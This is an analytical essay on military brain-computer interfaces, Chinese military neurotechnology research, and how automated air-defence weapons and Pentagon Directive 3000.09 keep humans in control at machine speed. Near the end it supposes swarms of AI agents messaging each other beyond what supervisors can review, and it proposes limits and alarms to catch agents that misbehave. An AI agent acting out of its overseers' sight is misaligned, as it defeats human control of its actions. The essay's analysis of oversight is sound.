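The forecast by Vahle, then an Air Force major, runs to 2040, so it could still prove right. But he recommended far more ordinary tools for immediate testing: body sensors that need no surgery, brain stimulation to help people multitask, and eye tracking, which doesn't read the brain at all, to help them work with machines. He expected "modest performance improvements" from these, and mainly hoped that trying them early would prepare the Air Force for harder choices later.

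The forecast that specialised operators will have implants by 2030 has the nearer deadline and looks very unlikely to come true. Implant trials still involve only patients, and nonsurgical interfaces are developing no faster. If contractors start work on DARPA's Firefox programme in 2027, they will finish in 2030 with components rather than a headset. An armed force could still implant devices in a few volunteers before then, but there is no public sign that any American service plans to.

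RAND's 2020 review of the technology contains two shorter-term predictions, which have fared differently. One came from researchers funded by DARPA and the US Army, who had enabled a user to control a swarm of drones with brain signals. They thought the military could use their technology within five to ten years, which means between 2025 and 2030 if counted from the review. That period has not ended, but NeuroDoctrine's flight of three small drones suggests that the field is still at the demonstration stage.

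The other prediction, a medical one, came from Krishna Shenoy of Stanford University. In 2017 he said he expected patients to have a fully implanted, wireless, self-calibrating device in "closer to five than 10 years", and to be able to use it around the clock without a caregiver's help. Neuralink's first patient received a wireless implant about seven years later, in January 2024. It may take another company or laboratory to meet every part of Shenoy's description, but the man with the speech implant had already used his at home without researchers present.

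Medical neural interfaces have probably stayed closer to schedule than military ones because even a slow, imperfect device helps a patient who can't move or speak, while a device for a healthy pilot has to work better than the pilot's own hands and voice.

Even the less ambitious idea of monitoring a soldier's brain has taken a long time. RAND reports that in 2008 the Air Force was already investigating command systems that used EEG and eye movements to assess an operator's mental state and "avoid cognitive bottlenecks before they occur".

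### The gap between demonstration and use

A more recent proposal, Samso Pericon's *Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026), describes how a pilot or mission operator might work with several unmanned systems, with monitoring as the first step. Samso Pericon runs the firm Synarea Insights. The Naval Postgraduate School published her paper in the proceedings of its acquisition symposium, with a disclaimer that it isn't the school's or the Navy's policy. The paper presents a system design and doesn't report building or testing it.

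Her account of the problem is close to Emondi's. She thinks machine autonomy is growing faster than people's ability to manage it, and she wants to preserve human authority. But she thinks the bottleneck is mainly the person's mental capacity. In her example, an operator with poor communications has to interpret sensor data, an AI's recommendations and changing threats all at once. An ordinary display may add information just when the operator is less able to absorb it.

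Her system would estimate the operator's workload from EEG, eye movements, other bodily signals and behaviour. It would first check that these measures agreed with one another and with events in the mission. If the operator seemed overloaded, it could simplify the display or recommend passing some tasks to another person or machine. The operator would still issue commands in the usual way, so this use of EEG doesn't depend on sending orders faster.

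Samso Pericon acknowledges a "critical transition gap" between controlled demonstrations and equipment that soldiers can rely on. Systems can estimate workload or attention in the laboratory, but EEG's usual problems with calibration and movement make them unreliable elsewhere. She argues that the remaining limits are "architectural rather than purely technical", meaning that nobody has yet combined sensing, autonomy and security into one dependable system. She is partly right, because a good fatigue detector is little use if nobody has decided how the aircraft should respond to it. But she also says that the sensing isn't robust enough for operations, and a better architecture can't recover a signal that the sensor missed.

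Her plan has three phases and gives no dates for them. The first only monitors the operator. The second lets the machine adjust its displays and support within fixed limits. The third would explore deliberate commands from the brain, or signals sent into it. Each phase has to pass a test before the next begins, and the first must produce reliable estimates while operators are moving, tired and under stress. The direct link central to the military argument would therefore come only after the easier uses have worked.

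She also proposes the comparison that the target-detection experiments lacked. Evaluators would test the complete system against an ordinary interface and against one that judges workload from eye movements and behaviour, without brain signals. If EEG added no measurable benefit, an eye tracker might be enough, and EEG should stay in research, training or monitoring.

Her safeguards limit how much the system could help at machine speed. She says data about the operator's mental state should "never directly authorize lethal or safety-critical action", and she lists a safety-critical phase of the mission among the conditions for suspending the brain-based adjustments. That makes sense if the estimates could be wrong, because a display that rearranges itself during an attack could be dangerous. But the system might then switch off during the few seconds for which Emondi and the naval author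 wanted an interface. It would be most useful in the minutes before, when it could help an operator reach the decision less exhausted and better informed.

### What the Air Force is buying

In January 2026, the US Air Force was funding work much like the first phase of that plan, a $1.2 million study with Neurable, a company that builds EEG sensors into headphones. The study monitors cognitive fitness and does not involve controlling weapons. DARPA's N3 grant to Carnegie Mellon University alone was about 16 times as large.

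Monitoring was one of the seven tools in RAND's game but not among the three that players liked best. It is much easier to use safely, because a false reading of fatigue means an unnecessary break for the unit, and the wearer doesn't have to produce a clear command while under fire. Even a slow signal could be useful to the Air Force, since fatigue builds up over minutes and hours.

Some forecasters see monitoring as a first step toward more extensive augmentation. The National Defense University's *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier* describes a progression from WARP, which relays data on soldiers' condition and could summon medical supplies by drone, to "full cyborg integration". The same sensors could eventually regulate performance-enhancing drugs. Armed forces may move through these stages in order, but a headset that detects tiredness gives little reason to expect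 one that can recognise a decision to fire.

Neural monitoring can help people make good decisions, although it doesn't get an operator's order to the weapon any sooner. A commander who knows that a drone operator has lost concentration can replace them before a strike, and an overloaded operator can hand over some of their drones. Both make it more likely that the person approving an attack is able to judge it. The data could also give commanders more power over operators, and how they may use it depends on rules about consent and privacy.

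## Chinese military research and the argument from competition

The British and German generals assumed that potential adversaries would be less scrupulous about altering their soldiers. For American and European planners, the most important of those adversaries is China. A Chinese general's book, a laboratory drone, a national plan for medical implants and a headset supposedly worn by troops are separate kinds of evidence, though commentators often treat them as signs of the same thing. Nobody has publicly shown that the headset exists.

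### What Chinese officers and scholars have written

*Minds at War* (Kania, 2020) surveyed writing on brain science by officers and researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. These writers expected operations to become faster and more complicated, perhaps dramatically, and worried about the mental strain on commanders. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, predicted that "human-machine hybrid intelligence will be the highest form of future intelligence". Other writers considered "brain-machine fusion" as a future method of command.

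Wu Haitao, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, went further and imagined linking soldiers' brains into a single combat system that could seize "fleeting opportunities", much like the collective consciousness in the 2017 naval essay. He admitted that the technology was far from mature. Zhang Shibo, a former president of the PLA's National Defense University, wrote a book about enhancing soldiers through genetic engineering or human-machine interfaces (Wortzel, 2022).

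These writings are good evidence that senior people find the idea attractive. Some of them also controlled money, since Liu's commission was funding projects on military brain science and human enhancement. But the writings are weak evidence of what works, and Kania cautions that the feasibility of some of this thinking "remains to be seen". Foreigners can also mistake a retired Chinese general's views for official policy, just as a Chinese analyst would be badly wrong to take the American naval essay for Navy policy.

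### What Chinese laboratories have shown

China's research is, by most accounts, good. In *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas, Chang and colleagues identified 663 papers and 114 patents relevant to enhancing healthy people. They judged China's work on nonsurgical interfaces comparable with that of other scientifically advanced countries, and thought its work on implants was catching up. About 84 per cent of the papers had no foreign co-authors.

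The study deliberately excludes military applications, so its totals don't measure a weapons programme, but they include 24 papers whose first authors work at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Kania reports that a team there had studied interfaces for more than 20 years and used EEG to operate a robot, a vehicle and a computer. A PLA hospital supported work at Nankai University on an implant that reaches the brain through the jugular vein. In 2023 Nankai showed a monkey controlling a robotic arm with electrodes inside a blood vessel in its brain.

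The most directly military result with published figures comes from *Remote Brain-controlled Unmanned Aerial Vehicle System Based on Brain-machine Interface*, a Chinese paper on reconnaissance drones. Eight people used brain signals to steer a drone through a navigation task. On average, they completed 95 per cent of runs and took 100 seconds per run. This was significantly better than an "open-loop" version of the system, which doesn't use feedback to correct itself. However, the reported comparison is only between two brain-controlled systems, and an army would need to know how the system compares with a soldier using an ordinary controller.

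Max Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist who assessed the literature for the CSET study, called the brain-controlled drones and swarms in Chinese papers "gimmicks at this point" because he thought manual control still carried more information and performed better. He was more impressed by devices that detect fatigue, attention or mood, which an ordinary controller can't do. A surprisingly large number of the Chinese papers were about emotion.

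### Industrial policy and fielded systems

China's 15th five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, lists neural interfaces as a "future industry" alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G communications. Open Forum's *Mind wars* takes this to mean that the Chinese government sees the human brain as a domain of strategic competition. That may be true, but being listed with nuclear fusion and 6G is weak evidence of a plan to give soldiers neural interfaces.

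China's existing brain-computer interface industry is mostly civilian. China Briefing's *China’s Brain-Computer Interface Industry* values it at 3.2 billion yuan (about $446 million) in 2024, with nonsurgical products making up around 82 per cent of the market. *Mind Over Matter* (Siddiqui, 2025) describes China's first clinical trial of an implant inside the brain, in which a man who had lost all four limbs learned to play chess and racing games.

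Hannas and colleagues believe that official guidelines from February 2024 state "unambiguously" that cognitive enhancement is a goal. The passages they quote only define "augmentative" interfaces as those that improve the perception, thinking or movement of people with normal abilities, and a government may define a kind of research in order to regulate it. Companies' own plans support their view better. NeuraMatrix, which grew out of Tsinghua University, openly aims to raise people's cognitive power by merging human and artificial intelligence.

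Civilian advances can still reach the military. China has a national policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the PLA draws on universities and companies, and a local plan in Tianjin called for research into brain-controlled unmanned systems and automatic sniper rifles. The industrial evidence therefore strongly suggests that China will have the skilled engineers and factories to make interfaces if its armed forces want them, but it is much weaker evidence that they have ordered any.

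There is hardly any public evidence of fielded systems. Gielas writes that the United States and China are field-testing interfaces, but armed forces test many devices they never adopt. Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence firm, is alarmed about China's progress and expects it to have advanced cognitive weapons within the decade, but its report *Cognitive Warfare* found no public information that China was fielding working interfaces. The PLA might well keep such a device secret, so the lack of public information doesn't prove that none exists, but anyone who claims there is one needs other evidence.

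### The 2021 restrictions over "brain-control weaponry"

In December 2021 the US government came close to making that claim. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), which restricted exports to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes. The bureau alleged that they used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including "purported brain-control weaponry". Exporters now needed a licence to send them American goods or technology covered by the export rules, and the government would normally refuse it. According to Fox Business' *Commerce Dept blacklists 37 entities over ties to China, Iran military modernization*, the official justification was that technology for medical innovation must not serve uses contrary to American security.

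The only published evidence is a reference to a "body of information". The rule doesn't describe a weapon or cite a document, and Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities* notes that the department did not elaborate. This is legally enough, because a committee of government departments can list an organisation by majority vote if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the organisation poses a significant risk to American interests. The government may have had convincing intelligence, but the public cannot judge it.

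It isn't clear what kind of weapon the bureau meant. Chinese authors distinguish *naokong*, control by the brain (such as a drone steered by thought), from *kongnao*, control of the brain (such as a device that disrupts an enemy's thinking). The English phrase "brain-control weaponry" could mean either. According to a digest by CCAS, an Indian research centre, a senior American official told reporters that China's intended military applications included "brain machine interfaces", which suggests control by the brain.

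Chinese military writing suggests the other meaning. CNAS (2019) reports that He Fuchu, then president of the academy, had predicted "brain control" weapons as early as 2015. In Kania's translation, he anticipated "a new brain-control weaponry" that would interfere with and control people's consciousness. The bureau's phrase is very close to this, and the bureau added the cautious word "purported", so the phrase may have come from He Fuchu's writing rather than from a weapon anyone had found, though this is a guess.

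The phrase "brain control" can also refer to something that needs no neurotechnology. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War* quotes a June 2020 passage about a coming "battle for brain control" from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal, and uses the term for China's effort to defeat the Taiwanese psychologically before any invasion. A reader who counts every Chinese reference to brain control as a reference to neural interfaces will greatly overestimate China's neural interface programme.

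The list of institutes is also odd. It includes institutes for toxicology, blood transfusion and veterinary research but omits the Institute of Military Cognition and Brain Science, where Kania places the academy's work on interfaces. That institute may have changed its name, or the entry for the academy as a whole may cover it. The restrictions show what American officials suspected, but they are poor evidence that China had a working brain-controlled weapon.

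### Whether Chinese authors want to keep people in charge

Chinese authors share Emondi's concern about speed, and some want people to keep authority, but they seem to connect the two less often than he does.

Kania describes a debate in the PLA over how much to leave to machines. Some scholars warn against autonomous decisions in general. Others would eventually automate tactical command and delegate some authority in campaigns, but insist that humans control strategic decisions, with AI only assisting. So the authority premise has Chinese supporters. But the scholars who divide command by level would keep people in control of the slowest decisions, and a leader who has a day to decide whether to widen a war doesn't need a faster connection to a computer.

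The reasons given for interfaces in the same literature are speed, efficiency and flexibility. Kania reports that PLA thinkers want to raise human performance so that people can keep pace with more complex warfare, which is close to what DARPA wanted in 2018. The Italian research institute T.wai (2026) finds that Chinese authors see pairing human and machine intelligence as the way to gain an edge, and don't present the two as competitors. If AI is a partner from the start, there is less reason to argue that people must connect to it to stay in control.

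The recent technical papers follow the same pattern. *Military application prospects and challenges of brain computer interface technology* (Liu, Li and Zhou, 2024) comes from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. It discusses using interfaces to help operate weapons, enhance soldiers, monitor and regulate their mental states, and treat injuries to their nervous systems. Its summary emphasises more intelligent weapons and more capable fighters. The summary names ethics, law, privacy and information security as challenges, but doesn't present human control as a reason to build the interfaces. Regulating a soldier's mental state could give commanders more control over the soldier.

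Xiong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Computer Interface Technology for Future Battlefield*, come closer to Emondi's argument. They propose combining an interface with a soldier's helmet, portable computer and firearm, so that the soldier can direct a drone swarm without complicated manual input. The proposal relies on the same bottleneck premise, and the soldier gives the orders. But they aim to reduce mental load, and they want algorithms to help interpret the battlefield and make decisions.

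The closest Chinese parallel to Musk is Gao Xiaorong, a civilian professor at Tsinghua and a founder of the field in China. Hannas and colleagues report that Gao said at a 2023 conference that interfaces would be the means of interacting with superintelligence. This is a much weaker claim than saying that interfaces would let humans control it.

On this evidence, Chinese military authors argue for neural interfaces mainly on grounds of performance, as the Pentagon's study group did in *Cyborg Soldier 2050*. This conclusion is tentative because most of the evidence reaches English readers through analysts who were looking for signs of Chinese military advantage. Those analysts would be less likely to notice an officer who wrote mainly about keeping people responsible for weapons.

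### Two different rivals

The competition premise runs together a rival that builds faster autonomous weapons and a rival that builds better neural interfaces.

The earlier example of the ship's operator shows why the difference matters. The whole response took 3.3 seconds with hand controls and 2.8 with a perfect interface. If an autonomous rival's software perceives and decides in a tenth of a second, and its launcher needs the same half second as everyone else's, it responds in 0.6 seconds. The operator is then 2.7 seconds behind with hand controls and 2.2 seconds behind with the perfect interface, which closes less than a fifth of the gap.

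If the PLA automates tactical command, as some of its scholars propose, American neural interfaces would do little to help the United States against it. A navy facing such a rival would do better to automate part of its own defence within limits that people set beforehand, buy more interceptors, or jam the incoming weapons.

If a rival gave its soldiers better interfaces but still left decisions to them, they would act half a second sooner than an operator with hand controls. That could matter in a few engagements. But the rival's soldiers would still have to perceive and decide with human brains, and an enemy might jam their headsets in combat. It would be sensible to test whether the interface outperforms a joystick before copying it.

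A supporter of interfaces could object that China may build both autonomous weapons and neural interfaces. Kania describes Chinese expectations that commanders using brain-machine integration will direct highly autonomous weapons. Such a force could be formidable, but most of its speed would come from the weapons' autonomy. The interface would be worth adding only if it helped commanders supervise those weapons better than a good screen would.

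### How each side's forecasts feed the other's

China began its national brain project partly in response to the American one, according to Kania. She also reports that DARPA's decision to set up an office for biological technologies worried the PLA, and that the PLA studies the American military closely to catch up and to avoid technological surprise. American analysts in turn study what the PLA writes, and CSET recommends permanent monitoring of Chinese work on interfaces.

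Writers in third countries also discuss this competition. In *Le « centaure américain » contre « l'intelligence hybride » chinoise*, a paper for a French army research centre, Guérin (2023) sets an American "centaur", part human and part machine, against Chinese "hybrid intelligence", and asks whether the outcome of future wars is being decided now. The paper opens with an American example, Jan Scheuermann's flight in the F-35 simulator.

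An American prediction could end up being used as evidence for itself. Suppose a Chinese colonel reads the American forecast that special forces will have implants by 2030 and urges the PLA to keep up. An American analyst translates the colonel's article and cites it as proof that China is pursuing implants. The next American forecast then quotes the analyst, even though no new device exists.

Such a race could still become real. If both governments spend money because of each other's forecasts, their laboratories may eventually build something that works. But planners should give much more weight to measured performance, purchases and the number of trained users than to a foreign general's prediction, particularly if that prediction may be a response to their own.

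### The risk of waiting

The argument against waiting can hold even if some forecasts are wrong. Stinchfield (2023) analysed the network of organisations developing interfaces and concluded that the devices would soon be operational and spread across many sectors and regions. He thinks the devices will create incentives for conflict, and wants the armed forces of liberal democracies to respond.

Riesenhuber's assessment also supports the sceptics less than his remark about gimmicks suggests. He thought it highly likely that Chinese research would "within the near future" produce minimally invasive devices that record from and stimulate the brain at high bandwidth. Such devices might carry more information than manual controls, though Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second is a reason to doubt that healthy users would gain that much. If the estimate is wrong, the country with the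 most experienced surgeons, chip designers and volunteers will benefit first. An armed force that had done no research could need years to catch up, and export restrictions might not slow China much if its scientists need little foreign help.

Competition is a strong argument for research but a much weaker one for issuing interfaces to soldiers. A force can study implants in patients, develop defences against hacked headsets and train a small group of specialists without using anyone's brain to link a sensor to a missile. Research also carries risk, because the other side will notice it and may respond with research of its own.

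The most useful test would show whether healthy, trained operators can manage several drones better with a neural interface than with the best ordinary controls, including when the operators are tired or under attack. China could run that test in secret and learn the answer first, which is a good reason for other armed forces to run it themselves.

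## How existing machine-speed weapons keep people in charge

A navy that expects fast autonomous attackers can let machines run part of its defence within limits that people set beforehand. The United States and other countries have done this for decades. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the American systems Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can each select and attack targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Their crews work with ordinary screens and switches, so these weapons offer a way to keep people in charge at machine speed without a neural interface.

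### Rules that people set before an attack

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles, and protects a much larger area. Patriot does a similar job on land, with a mobile radar and launchers.

Crews control all three mostly through choices they make before an attack. The most basic is the mode. In a manual or semi-automatic mode, the system finds and tracks targets but a person has to fire, while in an automatic mode the system also fires. Crews can limit what the automatic mode may shoot at, based on such things as speed, height, direction and whether an aircraft answers an electronic request to identify itself. They can also limit where it may shoot, for instance by barring it from firing into a corridor that friendly aircraft use. While the system runs, somebody watches it and can order it to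 stop.

A captain whose destroyer is escorting tankers through a strait might approve a rule in the morning that lets the ship fire automatically at anything within 15 kilometres that flies low and fast towards it without identifying itself, except in the sector where airliners take off. If a missile comes over the horizon at noon, the ship fires within seconds. Nobody approves that particular shot, but the captain had decided hours earlier, with time to consult other officers, to fire on objects of that kind. If friendly jets are due at two o'clock, the captain can tighten the rule or switch to semi-automatic.

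The captain has exercised authority in advance. A neural interface would add almost nothing here, because approving a rule in ten minutes rather than eleven makes no difference. The drawback is that the captain decides about a kind of object without seeing the particular one that later turns up. This risk is smaller over open sea, where few harmless things behave like a missile, than over a city.

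The captain also needs to know what the system will do. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given shot. A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples, and nobody can list all of those rules. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing images with AI, was first trained mainly on data from American operations in Afghanistan. It was little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until it was trained on new satellite images. A captain can specify how fast an object must fly before Aegis may shoot at it, but can't specify nearly as precisely what a trained network will identify as a military vehicle. Experience with the older weapons is therefore only a partial guide to AI weapons that attack targets on the ground.

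### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. In both cases the system had misclassified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

John Hawley, who had studied Patriot's crews for the US Army Research Laboratory, examined the shootings in a 2017 report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, relying on his account, says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The group concludes that with so little time, it hardly mattered whether Patriot was in automatic or manual mode.

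The Army responded by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that a person had to bring them to ready before the system could fire. Before the second shooting, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, and the change set off an automatic engagement. Hawley thought the director either had not known this would happen or had forgotten it under pressure.

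A faster link between the director's brain and the launchers would have readied them slightly sooner without changing the result. The order arrived in time, but the director misunderstood what it would do. In Boyd's terms, this was a failure of orientation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes from these events that people who supervise fast weapons tend to slip into approving whatever the machine recommends, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and that time pressure makes this worse. It cites a 2021 study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who argue that decades of automated air defence have made a reduced human role seem normal.

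Two shootings are weak evidence of how supervisors behave in general, because cases in which a crew stopped a bad engagement rarely lead to well-known reports. But they show that a mode or safety step gives people control only if they know what it does. They also show a weakness of exercising authority in advance, since a system applies a faulty method of classifying targets as quickly as a sound one.

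### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original directive aimed to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The 2003 shootings are clear examples. The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

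The directive allows some weapons to fire without a person approving every shot, though many people take it to require that approval. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", and it sets conditions for developing and using such weapons. If every shot needed approval, no weapon could operate as the definition describes.

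The word "appropriate" allows the form of judgement to vary. For a strike on a house, it might well mean that an officer studies the house and approves the attack. For a Phalanx gun, people can exercise judgement when they choose the mode and decide when to switch it on. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must all act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The duty therefore applies to the captain who approved the rule earlier as well as to the sailor watching the screen. The directive also waives the senior review that other autonomous weapons need for some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks.

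This flexibility makes the policy workable for missile defence, but the phrase sets no minimum for how many seconds a supervisor must have or how much they must understand.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS wants the policy to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, rules about human judgement would also apply earlier, when software draws up the list of targets.

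The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new text seems to be public, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force.

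NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports on revised targeting doctrine from April 2026 that describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future, but we can't infer much from the official's assurance about future systems. On 30 September Hegseth told the Pentagon to establish a pathway to a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*,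 though the command is still a concept.

People who exercise their authority beforehand depend heavily on testing before a weapon goes into service and on monitoring afterwards. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 GAO report that gives some reason to worry about both. GAO surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their projects in the field, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps to teach staff its guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small compared with the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, fixing these problems would probably improve human control of automatic weapons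 more than making a command a tenth of a second faster.

### A time budget for missile defence

Missile defence is the best case for the claim that fighting has outrun people, so it is worth working out how much an interface could contribute. The time available is

time available = detection distance / missile speed.

A ship that detects a missile 10 kilometres away has 33 seconds before it arrives if the missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. In the Berlin braking experiments, acting on brain and muscle signals saved 0.13 seconds, which is 0.4 per cent of that time. At 1,000 metres a second, the missile arrives in 10 seconds and the same saving is 1.3 per cent.

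The crew can't use all of that time to decide, because the interceptor has to reach the missile at a safe distance. Suppose it must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship and flies at 900 metres a second, both invented figures. It then needs 2.2 seconds to get there, so

latest launch = (detection distance − 2 km) / missile speed − 2.2 seconds.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
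|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the ship | 33 s | 10 s |
| Latest launch after detection | 24.4 s | 5.8 s |
| 0.13 s as a share of the flight | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.13 s as a share of the time before launch | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Even with the later deadline taken into account, the saving is small. It doesn't matter at all unless it lets the crew meet a deadline they would otherwise miss. An interface changes the outcome only when

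time needed with the interface ≤ time available < time needed by hand.

The earlier example of a ship's operator suggests how often that would happen. The operator took 2.8 seconds to perceive, decide and press a key, and the launcher took another half second. Against the faster missile, this operator succeeds if the ship detects it at 7.52 kilometres or more. An interface that saved 0.13 seconds would reduce that distance to 7.39 kilometres. The interface therefore makes the difference only if the missile first appears on the radar within that 130-metre band, because a key press is fast enough at longer distances and the operator is too late even with the interface at shorter ones. A perfect interface that saved the whole half second of preparing and moving would widen the band to 500 metres.

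In exchanges that last milliseconds, no device for sending commands can help the operator. An operator needs 0.3 seconds just to perceive something, so if one program attacks a network and another blocks it within 50 milliseconds, the exchange is over before the operator knows it began.

An interface might help in the middle range of fights, which give a person a few seconds, require many separate orders and leave little to think about in each. A missile raid could be like this. Suppose several of the slower missiles approach at once and the operator must approve an interceptor for each. At 2.8 seconds per approval, with half a second at the end for the launcher, the operator can approve eight before the deadline. Saving 0.13 seconds per approval would not quite allow a ninth. A perfect interface would allow ten, and stopping two more missiles could save the ship.

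A group of incoming missiles that leaves the operator two seconds to consider each one is probably the best case for a neural link in missile defence, but there are simpler options. The operator could approve the whole group with one key, or the ship could fire automatically at anything that fits the captain's rule. Considering each target separately is a poor use of human judgement if they are all obviously missiles, and two seconds isn't enough time if one of them might be an airliner.

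A neural interface would also have less hand movement to replace than the naval essay on pilots might suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that many weapons could keep a person in the loop without much delay because homing missiles and torpedoes already steer themselves. The person only has to authorise the target. A neural interface would be more useful where a person has to make many small corrections that a machine can't, and missile defence needs few of those.

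### Making the machine wait

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes slowing the weapon instead of speeding up the human's link to it. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks people or crewed targets, which it calls "autonomous lethal engagement". Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it but would have to notify Congress. Defences that must respond immediately would be exempt.

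The exemption is necessary because a five-second wait would require the ship in the example to detect the faster missile at 9.7 kilometres or more, compared with 7.5 kilometres for the operator who took 2.8 seconds. With the exemption, the proposal leaves Phalanx and similar systems much as they are. It would mainly affect new weapons that initiate attacks themselves, where a delay of a few seconds usually matters less.

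The rule would protect time for the parts of a response that a neural interface doesn't speed up. The group argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time keeps helping until about seven. A quicker route from brain to trigger wouldn't change either figure. Saving 0.13 seconds would free 2.6 per cent of a five-second window, and since the weapon has to wait anyway, the operator could use that time only to think.

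The evidence for choosing five seconds is weak, though. The figures of three and seven seconds appear to come from a laboratory study of how long drivers need to take in a traffic scene during automated driving. Drivers look for cars on a road, but a weapons operator may have to tell a fighter from a fishing boat using only a few symbols. By the group's own account of Patriot, operators with ten seconds or less can't properly process and override a recommendation, so five seconds is too short. The group concedes that its minimum makes judgement possible but doesn't guarantee it, and says that operators also need training and displays that explain why the machine chose a target.

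I would be misleading to treat the number as the main thing in the proposal.

 

The proposal's more useful effect may be that commanders would have to ask for an exception to remove people from a decision, and tell Congress about it. At present, those running a programme can remove people and argue that the remaining human judgement is "appropriate".

### Too much to supervise

Time limits don't help much if there are too many decisions. Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, make this point in an essay that calls human control of fast AI-run warfare an illusion. The essay is part of a September 2024 series (War Room, *Beyond Intuition*), so it predates the order to rewrite the directive by almost two years.

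Future commanders have been compared to Lucy, the sitcom character who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, she hides the ones she misses in her mouth, her blouse and her hat. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt sped up further.

Hill and Gerras argue that overloaded commanders will improvise. They may approve AI recommendations in bundles, accept them without checking, or quietly change the settings so that the AI decides more by itself. Each of these nominally keeps a human in the loop. But the commanders can't judge so many recommendations, and sending their approvals straight from the brain would only let them approve faster.

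The destroyer's captain also makes many decisions at once, by approving one rule for many future shots. But the captain does so openly and in advance, when other officers can question and test the rule. An exhausted operator who changes a setting in the middle of a battle has none of those protections, and others may not learn about the change until something goes wrong.

Hill and Gerras quote two Israeli intelligence officers on Lavender, the targeting system whose lists operators approved under pressure. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The other said another 36,000 were always waiting, which would take 200 hours at that pace. Twenty seconds is four times the proposed minimum and far slower than machine speed, but it was too short for the officer to investigate each person on the list, which could take hours.

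The problem would grow if the machines also messaged one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 AI agents defend a military network and each writes 60 messages a day to the others.

A supervisor who spent ten seconds on each of those 60,000 messages would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The agents could produce that many messages without any one of them writing quickly. But reading every message is only one way to catch agents that misbehave. Engineers could also stop the agents from contacting one another without permission, or have software raise an alarm when they do. Both are limits that people set beforehand, like the destroyer's rules. Once the supervisor knew about a problem, a neural interface would help them press "stop" slightly sooner.

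### Autonomy for a narrow class of defences

Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems that kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. A page about a podcast on their series, also from War Room, highlights the line "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." Hill and Gerras add that an AI built to consider risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person who relies on an AI adviser. To support this, they cite research in which people judged job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them. That research gives reason to worry about officers approving lists of targets, but it doesn't show that a machine would choose better alone.

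The Cipher Brief essay makes a more limited case, beginning with cyber defence. An AI that finds and repairs a flaw in an isolated computer can act without permission, because the effects stay in one place and someone can undo a bad repair, whereas no one can undo killing the wrong person. When reviewers can't check a system's work, the essay argues, the armed forces have two honest choices. They can slow the system or narrow its task until people can review it properly, or they can admit that it is autonomous and design its controls accordingly. Responsibility then falls more heavily on the developers, testers and commanders who decided what it could do.

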